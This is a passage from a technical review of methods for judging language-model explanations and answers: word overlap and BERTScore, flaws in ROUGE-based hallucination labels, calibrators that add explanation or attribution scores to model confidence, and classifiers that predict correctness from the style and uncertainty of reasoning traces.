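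### Comparing meanings instead of words

Some measures replace exact matches with degrees of similarity. The best known, BERTScore, uses a small language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context. Its precision version pairs each word of the explanation with the most similar word in the source and averages the similarities. Word overlap is the special case in which identical words have a similarity of 1 and all others 0.

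This makes the measure more tolerant of paraphrase, since "famous" can count as a partial match for "known". It can also detect some changes of role, because the vector for "James" may differ depending on whether he punches someone or gets punched.

But the same tolerance applies to errors. "Croatian" and "Ukrainian" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably close. Suppose their similarity is 0.8, the best match for "done" has a similarity of 0.6, and identical words count as 1. The false sentence about Yemchuk then scores 4.8/5 = 0.96, and the sentence about the artwork scores 6.6/7 = 0.94. The minimum is 0.94 with either nationality, so the true and false explanations get the same score, whereas plain overlap left a small gap between them. The same problem can occur with years and quantities, because the vector for a wrong number can be very close to the vector for the right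 one.

### Tests against human labels

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compares both kinds of measure on texts that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. The 11 datasets cover summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. The overlap measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the text's words found in the source with the share of the source's words found in the text. Ye and Durrett use only the first share, so these results are only indirect evidence about their score. The table gives the AUROC of the F1 score and of an entailment model on five of the datasets.

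| Dataset | Word overlap (F1) | BERTScore | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.826 |
| FRANK (summaries) | 0.761 | 0.843 | 0.894 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 0.511 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| QAGS-XSum (summaries) | 0.511 | 0.495 | 0.838 |
| MNBM (summaries) | 0.462 | 0.628 | 0.779 |
| Average of nine datasets | 0.638 | 0.714 | 0.815 |

The average leaves out two fact-checking datasets because one of the other methods in the comparison had trained on them.

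PAWS isolates the problem of word order. It contains pairs of sentences, created by swapping words, that share nearly all their vocabulary but often differ in meaning. In the source sentence of one pair, Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played the drums, and the other sentence reverses their roles. Word overlap performs almost exactly at chance on this dataset, as the "Jonathan punches James" example would suggest.

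Overlap can also work very well. On BEGIN, it beat the entailment model, which Honovich and colleagues found was because the supported replies shared far more words with the source than the unsupported ones did. A user who wants to rely on overlap can check a sample of labelled explanations for the same difference. There is no such difference where unsupported statements reuse the source's vocabulary, as in SYNTH.

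BERTScore improved the average by almost eight points and did much better on PAWS. The version in the table was trained on entailment data, which may explain part of its success, but one built on a general language model still averaged 0.701. On QAGS-XSum, however, BERTScore was no better than chance, while the entailment model scored 0.838. Contextual vectors evidently reduce the errors caused by ignoring word order, but they don't reliably detect false details.

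### Comparison with human-written explanations

Much of the research on explanations measures their word overlap with an explanation that a person wrote for the same question, rather than with the source. The usual measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, come from translation and summarisation. BLEU counts the short word sequences in a text that also occur in the human version, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Neither can check a new answer, because nobody has written a reference explanation for it, but this research does show how closely word overlap agrees with people's judgement of an explanation.

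*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) collected explanations of Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. Human ratings correlated better with BERTScore and BLEURT, another measure based on a language model, than with BLEU and ROUGE.

In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on questions about images. Annotators decided whether each of 3,566 generated explanations justified the answer. Of the ten measures compared with their ratings, BERTScore had the highest rank correlation, at 0.293, while ROUGE-L reached 0.238 and the standard version of BLEU 0.216. BLEURT also uses a language model, but its correlation of 0.248 was lower than the 0.288 of METEOR, an older word-matching measure.

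The correlations also varied with the type of question. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.399 on VQA-X, which has fairly simple explanations. On VCR, a dataset of film scenes, its correlation was only 0.050, which was not statistically significant. Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations in VCR are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to word a good one. The human-written explanations are also imperfect references, since annotators gave them an average of 79.3 out of 100.

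These correlations come only from questions that the models answered correctly, so they describe how well the measures pick out the better justifications of right answers, not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Leaving out wrong answers probably narrowed the range of quality among the justifications, which tends to lower a correlation.

People may also value qualities in an explanation that have little to do with shared wording. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human ratings of grammar but clearly less well with ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People often approved of explanations with low BLEU scores, and this mismatch was smaller with BERTScore but still present. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), BLEU and ROUGE tracked informativeness better than clarity for explanations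 of implicit hate speech, which does not match the findings of Clinciu and colleagues. That comparison covered only 68 explanations.

Researchers still use these measures despite the weak correlations. Sun uses both BLEU and BERTScore to compare generated explanations with human-written ones, as a sign of how plausible users would find the generated ones. In one of her experiments, the best BLEU score for a group of models was about 10.6 out of 100. A score this low makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but the explanations may still be good, because two good explanations can share few phrases.

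A more promising approach is to score explanations without a reference text. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) compared four such measures with human judgements of explanations. An "acceptability" score, from a model trained on people's decisions to accept or reject explanations, matched those judgements best on all three tasks.

### When overlap decides which answers are right

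Word overlap can also distort the evaluation of other checkers. To measure how well a checker detects wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE to decide. They usually label a model's answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 score against a reference answer is below 0.3.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give three examples of how the rule fails, and the scores are easy to work out:

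- The reference answer for the year of *Pride and Prejudice* is "1813". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has one matching word out of 12 and scores 0.15, so the rule labels it wrong.
- The reference for the number of episodes in a television season is "24 episodes". The answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50, so the rule labels it right.
- The reference for something that a topographic map shows is "relief". The answer "elevation" is also right but scores 0.

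The *Pride and Prejudice* error is the most common kind. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). This is below 0.3 when n is six or more, so an answer of that length is marked wrong however accurate it is.

This had a large effect on the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Without sample answers in the prompt, it got 7.8% of questions from real Google searches right when scored by ROUGE and 39.0% when scored by GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B with five short sample answers in the prompt, the scores were almost identical, at 28.1% and 29.2%. People who checked 200 of Mistral's answers agreed with GPT-4o-mini much more often than with ROUGE, although Janiak and colleagues had chosen those answers to include many on which the two scores disagreed.

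When labels depend on length, any checker that responds to length gets an inflated score. On Mistral's answers to the search questions, word count alone predicted the ROUGE labels with an AUROC of 0.934, but the judge's labels with only 0.634. The AUROC for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions, fell from 0.852 with the ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The effect was much smaller for Llama, and some of its scores rose under the judge's labels.

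Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore would not have solved the problem. With no sample answers in the prompt, ROUGE separated answers the judge marked right from those it marked wrong with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, while BERTScore reached 0.769 and 0.730. These rankings are respectable, which suggests that much of the problem came from applying one cut-off to answers of very different lengths.

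Ye and Durrett avoided this problem by judging the HotpotQA answers themselves. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.84 on the 100 answers they both labelled. They had noticed that "United States" scores zero when the reference answer is "US". Their results for the overlap score therefore don't depend on a second overlap score to decide which answers were right.

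## Small calibrators that add an explanation score to the model's confidence

The overlap score is a weak signal, but a calibrator can combine it with the model's confidence. The calibrator learns how much weight to give each from questions with known answers. Adjusting the confidence alone can also improve results, so a study of such a calibrator has to show how much the explanation score adds beyond that.

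### Attributions as explanations

Ye and Durrett built a calibrator of this kind in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021), before they turned to generated text. Their explanations were attributions, which are numerical estimates of how much each word of the input contributed to the model's answer. They trained RoBERTa to pick out answers from passages in SQuAD, a large set of reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on three other question sets, where it made many more mistakes.

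They used two methods of attribution, LIME and SHAP. Both hide random subsets of the words, record how the model's prediction changes, and fit a linear approximation to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted weight φᵢ is the attribution of word i. LIME gives the most weight to altered inputs that are close to the original, while SHAP also gives a lot of weight to inputs with few visible words. Either method takes a lot of computation, because Ye and Durrett had to run the model on 2,048 altered inputs for each question.

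Different questions contain different words, so a calibrator can't learn much from the attributions of individual words. Ye and Durrett therefore added up the attributions by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question or verbs in the passage. They gave 78 of these totals to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 500 labelled questions from the new set to predict whether the model's answer was right.

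Ye and Durrett compared their calibrator with a method that Kamath, Jia and Liang proposed in 2020 for selective question answering on unfamiliar data. That method is also a random forest, but Ye and Durrett's version uses only seven features: the probabilities of the model's five most likely answers, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. A third random forest, the control, used those seven features plus 78 that described which types of word occurred in the question, passage and answer, without any attributions. The full calibrator used all 85 of these features plus the 78 attribution totals.

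| Test set | F1 on all questions | Confidence alone | Kamath and colleagues' features | Control without attributions | With LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 68.0 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The last four columns give the area under the coverage-F1 curve. This works like coverage-accuracy AUC but gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference. A random ordering would give an area about equal to the F1 on all questions.

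Attributions improved on the control by 6.4 points on SQuAD-Adv, but by only 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on the ordinary version of HotpotQA. The two small gains were consistent over 20 random splits, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all three sets, which Ye and Durrett suggest is because an input with only a few visible words may not be a meaningful question.

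A user with access to the model's weights could often do better by using the 500 labels to train the model further. This raised the area to 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, but on TriviaQA the area reached only 77.6, below the calibrator's.

### Why the adversarial set gained most

SQuAD-Adv adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. Suppose the question is "Who founded Acme Bank?" and the added sentence is "Tom Reed founded Bolt Bank." A model that answers "Tom Reed" has matched "founded" and "Bank" but ignored "Acme". Hiding "Acme" would barely change its prediction, so the proper nouns in the question get a low attribution. They would get a high attribution if the model had used the name to find the right sentence.

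Attribution to proper nouns in the question was the most important feature on SQuAD-Adv, while the model's own confidence was the most important on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

The table shows a second reason. On SQuAD-Adv, ranking answers by confidence was only 2.9 points better than a random order, compared with 14.6 points on TriviaQA and 9.4 on HotpotQA. The added sentences led the model to make confident mistakes, so there was more for another signal to correct. We can therefore infer little from an adversarial set about how much an explanation score would help on ordinary questions.

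### The same calibrator without the explanation

Without the control, gains from other sources could have been credited to the attributions. Ye and Durrett also took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. A calibrator that used only the model's probabilities reached 56.7%, and one with LIME attributions reached 75.0%.

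The control reached 74.0%, so nearly all of the 18-point gain came from features such as whether the two texts shared nouns, not from the explanations. The calibrator had mostly learned to do the task itself. This is possible when there are only two answers, because predicting that the model is wrong also gives the right answer.

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, repeated the SHAP version on six question sets. They also trained some models on additional questions that larger language models had generated by altering the originals. The table compares a calibrator that used only confidence with one that used SHAP attributions, for the original model and for one also trained on questions from Flan-UL2, a Google language model.

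| Test set | Original: confidence | Original: SHAP | Extra training: confidence | Extra training: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 68.5 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The gain was again largest on the adversarial set. For the original model, the gain on TriviaQA was also large, at 13.5 points, but the comparison lacks a control that uses the same word types without attributions. In Ye and Durrett's experiment, SHAP improved on such a control by only 0.6 points on TriviaQA, so other features may account for much of the 13.5 points.

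Attributions also helped less once the model's own confidence ranked its answers better. After the extra training, the gain on TriviaQA shrank to about two points, and on HotpotQA the calibrator with attributions was slightly worse. The exception was BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where the gain was about four points both before and after the training.

Adding attributions mostly improved how well confidence ranked the answers. Sachdeva and colleagues measured calibration with MacroCE, which averages how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers and how far it exceeds 0 on wrong ones. Lower is better, and giving every answer the same confidence scores 0.5. For the original model on SQuAD-Adv, attributions raised the AUC by almost 16 points but improved MacroCE only from 0.474 to 0.471. Average confidence was still only about 0.06 higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

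### A linear calibrator for generated explanations

With GPT-3, Ye and Durrett replaced the attributions with a single number, the overlap score of the explanation that the model had generated. They also replaced the random forest with a linear model:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

On E-SNLI, p is the list of the model's probabilities for the three labels (true, false and neither), v is the overlap score, and [p; v] is that list with v added at the end. The calibrator multiplies these four numbers by the weights in W and adds the constants in b to get one score for each label. Softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities. The control is the same formula without v, p̂ = softmax(Wp + b), which is a standard way to recalibrate probabilities.

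Each training example for the calibrator takes four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer that is not in the prompt.
2. Run the language model on it with the usual prompt, which contains a few worked examples with human-written explanations.
3. Record the model's probabilities and compute the overlap score of the explanation it generates.
4. Store these numbers with the correct label, or, for HotpotQA, with whether the model's answer was right.

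The model generates the explanations for the additional questions and a program scores them, so nobody has to write or grade them. Only the examples in the prompt needed human explanations, 32 for E-SNLI and six for HotpotQA.

Ye and Durrett designed the calibrator partly to use examples that didn't fit into the prompt. Another way to use them was to choose the most similar examples for each test question, but with 128 labelled examples this improved accuracy on E-SNLI by only two or three points. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a user today could include all 128. The 2022 results can't show whether a calibrator would still be worth training in that case.

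### How the overlap score can change a decision

In the bowling example, the premise describes a person in black and the statement is that the person is a girl. The right label is "neither". Suppose the model answers "true" and explains that "the person is a girl". Three of the explanation's five words occur in the premise, so v = 0.6. The probabilities and weights below are invented.

Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.50 for "true", 0.10 for "false" and 0.40 for "neither". The calibrator multiplies each probability by 4 to get a score, then adds −3v + 2.4 to the score for "neither". The next table shows the results for this explanation and for one with an overlap of 0.9.

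| Label | Score at v = 0.6 | Probability | Score at v = 0.9 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 2.0 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| false | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| neither | 1.6 − 1.8 + 2.4 = 2.2 | 0.50 | 1.6 − 2.7 + 2.4 = 1.3 | 0.29 |

With these weights, the calibrator changes the answer from "true" to "neither" whenever the overlap is below two thirds. A calibrator without v could also favour "neither" by adding a constant to its score, but it would treat both explanations the same way.

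The invented weights make low overlap count in favour of "neither", because explanations for that label tend to bring in new words. The formula allows the real calibrator to learn this pattern, but whether it did is unknown. If it did, the overlap score would improve accuracy on E-SNLI without measuring whether any explanation was true.

### Results on E-SNLI

A calibrator can change the model's answer on E-SNLI, so Ye and Durrett measured accuracy. All the calibrators in the next table work on answers the model gave before its explanations. Figures after ± are standard deviations over five sets of training examples.

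| Labels | Probabilities only | Probabilities and overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.4 ± 1.8 | 64.2 ± 2.6 | −0.2 |
| 64 | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 65.8 ± 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 96 | 65.4 ± 1.6 | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 65.4 ± 1.9 | 68.5 ± 1.2 | 3.1 |

With 32 labels, the explanation score added nothing. Recalibrating the probabilities stopped helping at 64 labels, while the version with overlap kept improving. The weights on v probably need more examples because overlap is a noisy signal.

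Ye and Durrett describe the best result as 12 points better than prompting without explanations, which gave 56.8%. Only about a quarter of that gain came from the overlap score:

- asking for an explanation after the answer raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 59.4%;
- recalibrating the probabilities added 6.0 points, for 65.4%;
- adding the overlap score contributed the last 3.1 points, for 68.5%.

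On a test set of 250 questions, 3.1 points is about eight answers. If the five runs of each method were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so the choice of training examples is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But all the runs used the same 250 questions, and the difference could be larger or smaller on another test set.

### Results on HotpotQA

For the adversarial HotpotQA questions the calibrator leaves the answer alone and only adjusts the confidence in it. Here p is just the probability of the answer the model gave, so the formula amounts to

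confidence = σ(w₁p + w₂v + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w₂ is half of w₁, an answer with an overlap score 0.2 higher can make up for a probability 0.1 lower.

Ye and Durrett didn't report a calibrator trained on p alone for this task. As long as w₁ is positive, such a calibrator keeps the answers in the same order, so its coverage-accuracy AUC is the same as the uncalibrated model's. The uncalibrated result can therefore serve as the missing control.

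| Method, explanation first | 32 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 64.4 ± 2.9 | 64.4 ± 2.9 |
| With a RoBERTa encoding of the text | 65.6 ± 3.9 | 66.1 ± 3.2 |
| With overlap | 66.0 ± 3.9 | 68.8 ± 3.0 |

The uncalibrated method needs only the six examples in its prompt, so its result is the same in both columns. The method in the second row replaces v with a vector from RoBERTa, to test whether any extra information about the text would help as much as the explanation score. With 64 labels, the vector did not help as much, but it was at a disadvantage because it gives the calibrator many more numbers to learn from with so little data.

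The spread across runs is large compared with the gains. If the five runs are treated as independent, the gain of 1.6 points with 32 labels has a standard error of about 2.2, so it could easily be chance. The gain of 4.4 points with 64 labels has a standard error of 1.9. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because much of the spread probably comes from some prompts making the model more accurate than others, which affects every method. Reporting the difference within each run, as Ye and Durrett did in 2021, would have removed that part of the spread.

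With the model's accuracy at 58.2%, the highest possible AUC is 89.7. Confidence alone covered 20% of the gap between these two figures, and adding overlap raised this to 34%. When the model answered first, its accuracy was 51.5%, and the calibrator raised AUC from 58.4 to 62.6, which is an increase from 20% to 32% of the corresponding gap. The calibrator therefore did about as well in the answer-first order, and AUC was lower because the model was less accurate.

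A checker could use the human labels from the earlier annotation to rank all 199 answers with factual explanations above the 51 with nonfactual ones, ordering the answers randomly within each group. With 152 right answers in the first group and 3 in the second, its AUC would be 74.8, which is 43% of the way from random to perfect for that prompt. Even perfect knowledge of factuality would therefore achieve less than half of the possible improvement, although combining it with the model's confidence might do better.

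### A change of domain

A calibrator learns how a signal relates to correctness on one kind of question, but that relation may not hold on another kind. Ye and Durrett tested this in 2021 by training the random forests on one question set and applying them to another without new labels.

| Trained on | Tested on | Confidence alone | Kamath and colleagues' features | Control without attributions | With LIME attributions |
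|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD-Adv | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 |

The calibrator with attributions transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where it was about one point better than using the model's confidence alone. Every calibrator was worse than leaving the confidence unchanged when transferred between the adversarial set, SQuAD-Adv, and either of the other two. The features that helped most on SQuAD-Adv reflected a weakness specific to its added sentences.

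Too few labels can have a similar effect even without a change of domain. With 100 training examples from TriviaQA, the calibrator using Kamath and colleagues' features scored 74.8, almost two points below confidence alone. The version with attributions scored 77.2, slightly above confidence alone.

Kamath and colleagues' own setting is an easier test. The calibrator trains on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from one new domain, and is tested on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from another. When Ye and Durrett used this setting, attributions improved on the control for every pair of domains, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. But half of the test questions came from SQuAD, where the model was right far more often. A calibrator can therefore do well partly by recognising familiar questions, which helps less when all the questions are new.

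These tests did not include the linear calibrator with overlap, but its formula suggests how a change of domain would affect it. If explanations in the new domain used more paraphrase, every overlap score might fall by 0.2. On a task like HotpotQA, all the confidences would then fall, but the answers would still be ranked in the same order, so coverage-accuracy AUC would not change. However, a user who answered only when confidence was above a fixed threshold would abstain too often. On a task like E-SNLI, the answers could change, because with the invented weights above, the score for "neither" would rise by 0.6 on every question.

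A more serious problem arises if overlap no longer indicates whether an explanation is true in the new domain. On the SYNTH puzzles, true and false explanations both get an overlap score of 1.0, so no weight on v could help.

### Judged reasoning steps as an input

Newer methods replace word overlap with richer information about the explanation. *CoT-UQ* (2025) uses the steps of a chain of thought to estimate the uncertainty of each response, whereas most earlier methods estimated uncertainty for the prompt as a whole.

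*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the 2022 design because it also starts from a confidence value and corrects it with evidence from the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answers a question with a chain of thought, and a small network uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. A larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, then labels each step by whether the source supports it, whether it fits the previous steps and whether it helps establish the conclusion. A logistic calibrator combines the network's estimate with the share of steps that pass and various other features.

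The next table compares it with isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates the network's estimate without using any other features. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

| Test set | Brier score, estimate only | Brier score, with reasoning features | ECE, estimate only | ECE, with reasoning features |
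|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.157 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| MuSiQue | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| bAbI | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| StrategyQA | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.038 | 0.033 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is far larger than any Ye and Durrett found, but on StrategyQA it almost disappears. One difference is that Yu and colleagues graded StrategyQA's yes-or-no answers by exact match, while on the other three sets the model that labelled the steps also decided which answers were right. If that model misjudges a question, it may make the same mistake in both tasks, and the calibrator will then appear more accurate than it is.

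Shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole gain. Two larger models agreed with about 96% of the judge's verdicts on HotpotQA answers, so few of those verdicts are likely to be errors specific to that judge. StrategyQA also had only 160 validation questions for fitting the calibrator, compared with 3,702 for HotpotQA, and its questions depend more on background knowledge. Grading the HotpotQA answers independently would help separate these explanations.

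Yu and colleagues call the last three sets in the table out-of-distribution tests because the network that reads the activations was trained only on HotpotQA. But they refitted the calibrator on validation questions from each new set. The results therefore show that the method can adapt when labelled questions are available, but don't test the kind of transfer that failed between SQuAD-Adv and the other sets in 2021.

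The comparison with isotonic regression also doesn't isolate the value of the judged steps, because the calibrator can use 37 features and only five of them come from the judge's labels. The others include word probabilities, the number of steps and the difficulty of the task. Yu and colleagues' main ablation removes parts of the network that produces the first estimate. A control closer to Ye and Durrett's would use the same calibrator without the judge's five features.

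## Predicting correctness from the wording and shape of long reasoning

*ChainUQ* relied on a second model to judge each reasoning step. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead use the length, wording and structure of the reasoning, without checking any of its claims, to predict whether the answer is right.

A classifier can measure many features of long reasoning. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1's responses to olympiad-level problems averaged 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). A response that long can show signs of trouble, such as abandoned approaches, repeated calculations and frequent use of "wait".

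### The usual recipe

Most of these studies follow the same steps:

1. Collect traces for questions with known answers, and label each trace by whether its final answer is right.
2. Turn each trace into a list of numbers, or features, such as its length or the share of its steps that check earlier work.
3. Train a classifier on some of the traces.
4. Score the remaining traces with it and report the AUROC.

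The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. It has the same form as Ye and Durrett's calibrator for HotpotQA but uses more features. Researchers first rescale the features to the same spread so that their weights can be compared. Some add a lasso penalty, which sets the weights of the least useful features to zero. The main alternative is boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike a plain logistic regression, boosted trees can learn, for example, that backtracking is a bad sign only in short traces.

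In cross-validation, researchers split the traces into several parts, often five, and test the classifier on each part after training it on the others. The test traces are new to the classifier, but they come from the same models and question sets as the training traces.

### Length, hedging and repetition

In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to train three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to write explanations that better support their answers. In a side experiment, they tested whether simple features of an explanation's style could reveal a wrong answer. They measured its length, number of steps, average sentence length, share of digits, repetition and variety of vocabulary. They also counted hedges such as "maybe", connectives such as "therefore" and signs of backtracking such as "wait". The prompt asked for a short chain of thought, so these explanations are much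 shorter than most reasoning traces.

The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression on these features for each model before training, after training that rewarded only correct answers, and after training that also rewarded explanations that supported the answer.

| Questions | Model | Before training | Right answers only | Answers and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | Ministral 3 | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
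| | Qwen2.5 | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.741 |
| | Gemma 2 | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.695 |
| MedQA | Ministral 3 | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.552 | 0.539 | 0.591 |
| | Gemma 2 | 0.537 | 0.503 | 0.554 |
| OpenBookQA | Ministral 3 | 0.610 | 0.568 | 0.627 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.495 | 0.542 | 0.581 |
| | Gemma 2 | 0.560 | 0.489 | 0.503 |

Style helped predict correctness on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, but was a weak predictor on the medical questions in MedQA and the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA. Each test used 500 questions, so these AUROCs have a standard error of about 0.03. Before training, only Ministral's results on the medical and science questions were clearly better than chance.

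Xiong and colleagues highlight the difference between 0.592 and 0.741 for Qwen2.5 on MathQA. About half of that difference arises because rewarding only right answers had made the explanations less informative than before training. The gain over the original model is 0.076, roughly two standard errors, and Gemma 2 showed almost no gain.

Some of the success on MathQA may also come from failures that are obvious without a classifier. Xiong and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it had no readable final answer. A model that gets stuck repeating itself may never reach an answer, and its long, repetitive text will stand out. The paper does not report how many such responses there were.

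### Kinds of reasoning step

Word counts can't distinguish a trace that checks a finished calculation from one that keeps changing its approach. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 label every sentence as one of eight types. The types, adapted from Alan Schoenfeld's research on how people solve mathematical problems, are reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying, monitoring and answering. GPT-5's labels matched human labels for 86% of 7,067 sentences.

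They then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to 500 traces from five reasoning models. The features were mainly the share of tokens in each type and the number of transitions between each pair of types. A large share of exploring tokens was the strongest sign of a wrong answer, with a weight of −0.54. Transitions from exploring to monitoring (+0.41) or analysing (+0.31) were associated with right answers, while transitions from exploring to verifying (−0.45) or straight to the answer (−0.41) were associated with wrong ones.

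It's hard to know how far to trust these weights, because Li and colleagues report no AUROC, accuracy or test on held-out traces for the classifier. The penalty also left 50 features with nonzero weights, which is a lot for 500 traces.

Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, did report such a test. They used traces from seven reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B divided the traces into steps and labelled the steps using six types of thinking from educational psychology: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people.

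Zoumpoulidi and colleagues balanced the data so that each combination of model and problem set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which left 9,132 traces. Otherwise, the classifier could have scored well just by recognising a strong model or an easy problem set.

| Features | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.613 | 62.3% |
| Length, shares of step types and transitions | 0.676 | 63.1% |

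The step types improved the ranking, but the classifier got only about 70 more of the 9,132 traces right, which is a small gain for running a 70-billion-parameter model over every trace.

Length had by far the largest weight, and longer traces were more often wrong. One likely reason is that harder problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. The balancing doesn't remove this effect, because each problem set still contains easier and harder problems. Comparing several traces for the same problem would show whether length still predicts mistakes when difficulty is held constant.

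The two studies also disagree about which transitions matter. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that moving from applying a method to evaluating the result was the best sign of a right answer. The closest equivalent in Li and colleagues' scheme, moving from implementing to verifying, isn't among their 50 features. The studies use different categories and problems, and lasso can choose almost arbitrarily between features that carry similar information, so neither list is a reliable description of good reasoning.

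### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, ignored the text and looked at the model's probabilities as it wrote. At each position in a trace, they computed three measures of uncertainty:

- entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens;
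- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose, which is highest at p = 0.5;
- ‖∇p‖², which estimates how much p would change if the model's weights changed slightly.

They applied each measure to both the next token and the model's final answer, which produced six curves for each trace. They summarised each curve with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter; the slope of a straight line fitted to it; and how well that line fits. This gave 30 features for each trace.

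The next table compares a logistic regression on these profiles with Self-Certainty, an earlier score that measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and ProntoQA contains small logic puzzles.

| Model | GSM8K: profile | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: profile | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
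| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles did much better than Self-Certainty for the Llama models on GSM8K. For the two models trained to write long reasoning, the advantage was smaller (the distilled DeepSeek R1) or disappeared (Qwen3). Boosted trees, though more flexible than logistic regression, did worse in nine of the ten tests.

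Grünefeld and colleagues did not compare their profiles with trace length alone as a predictor of correctness. Length may affect the slope, because if uncertainty falls by the same total amount in two traces, it falls less per token in the longer one.

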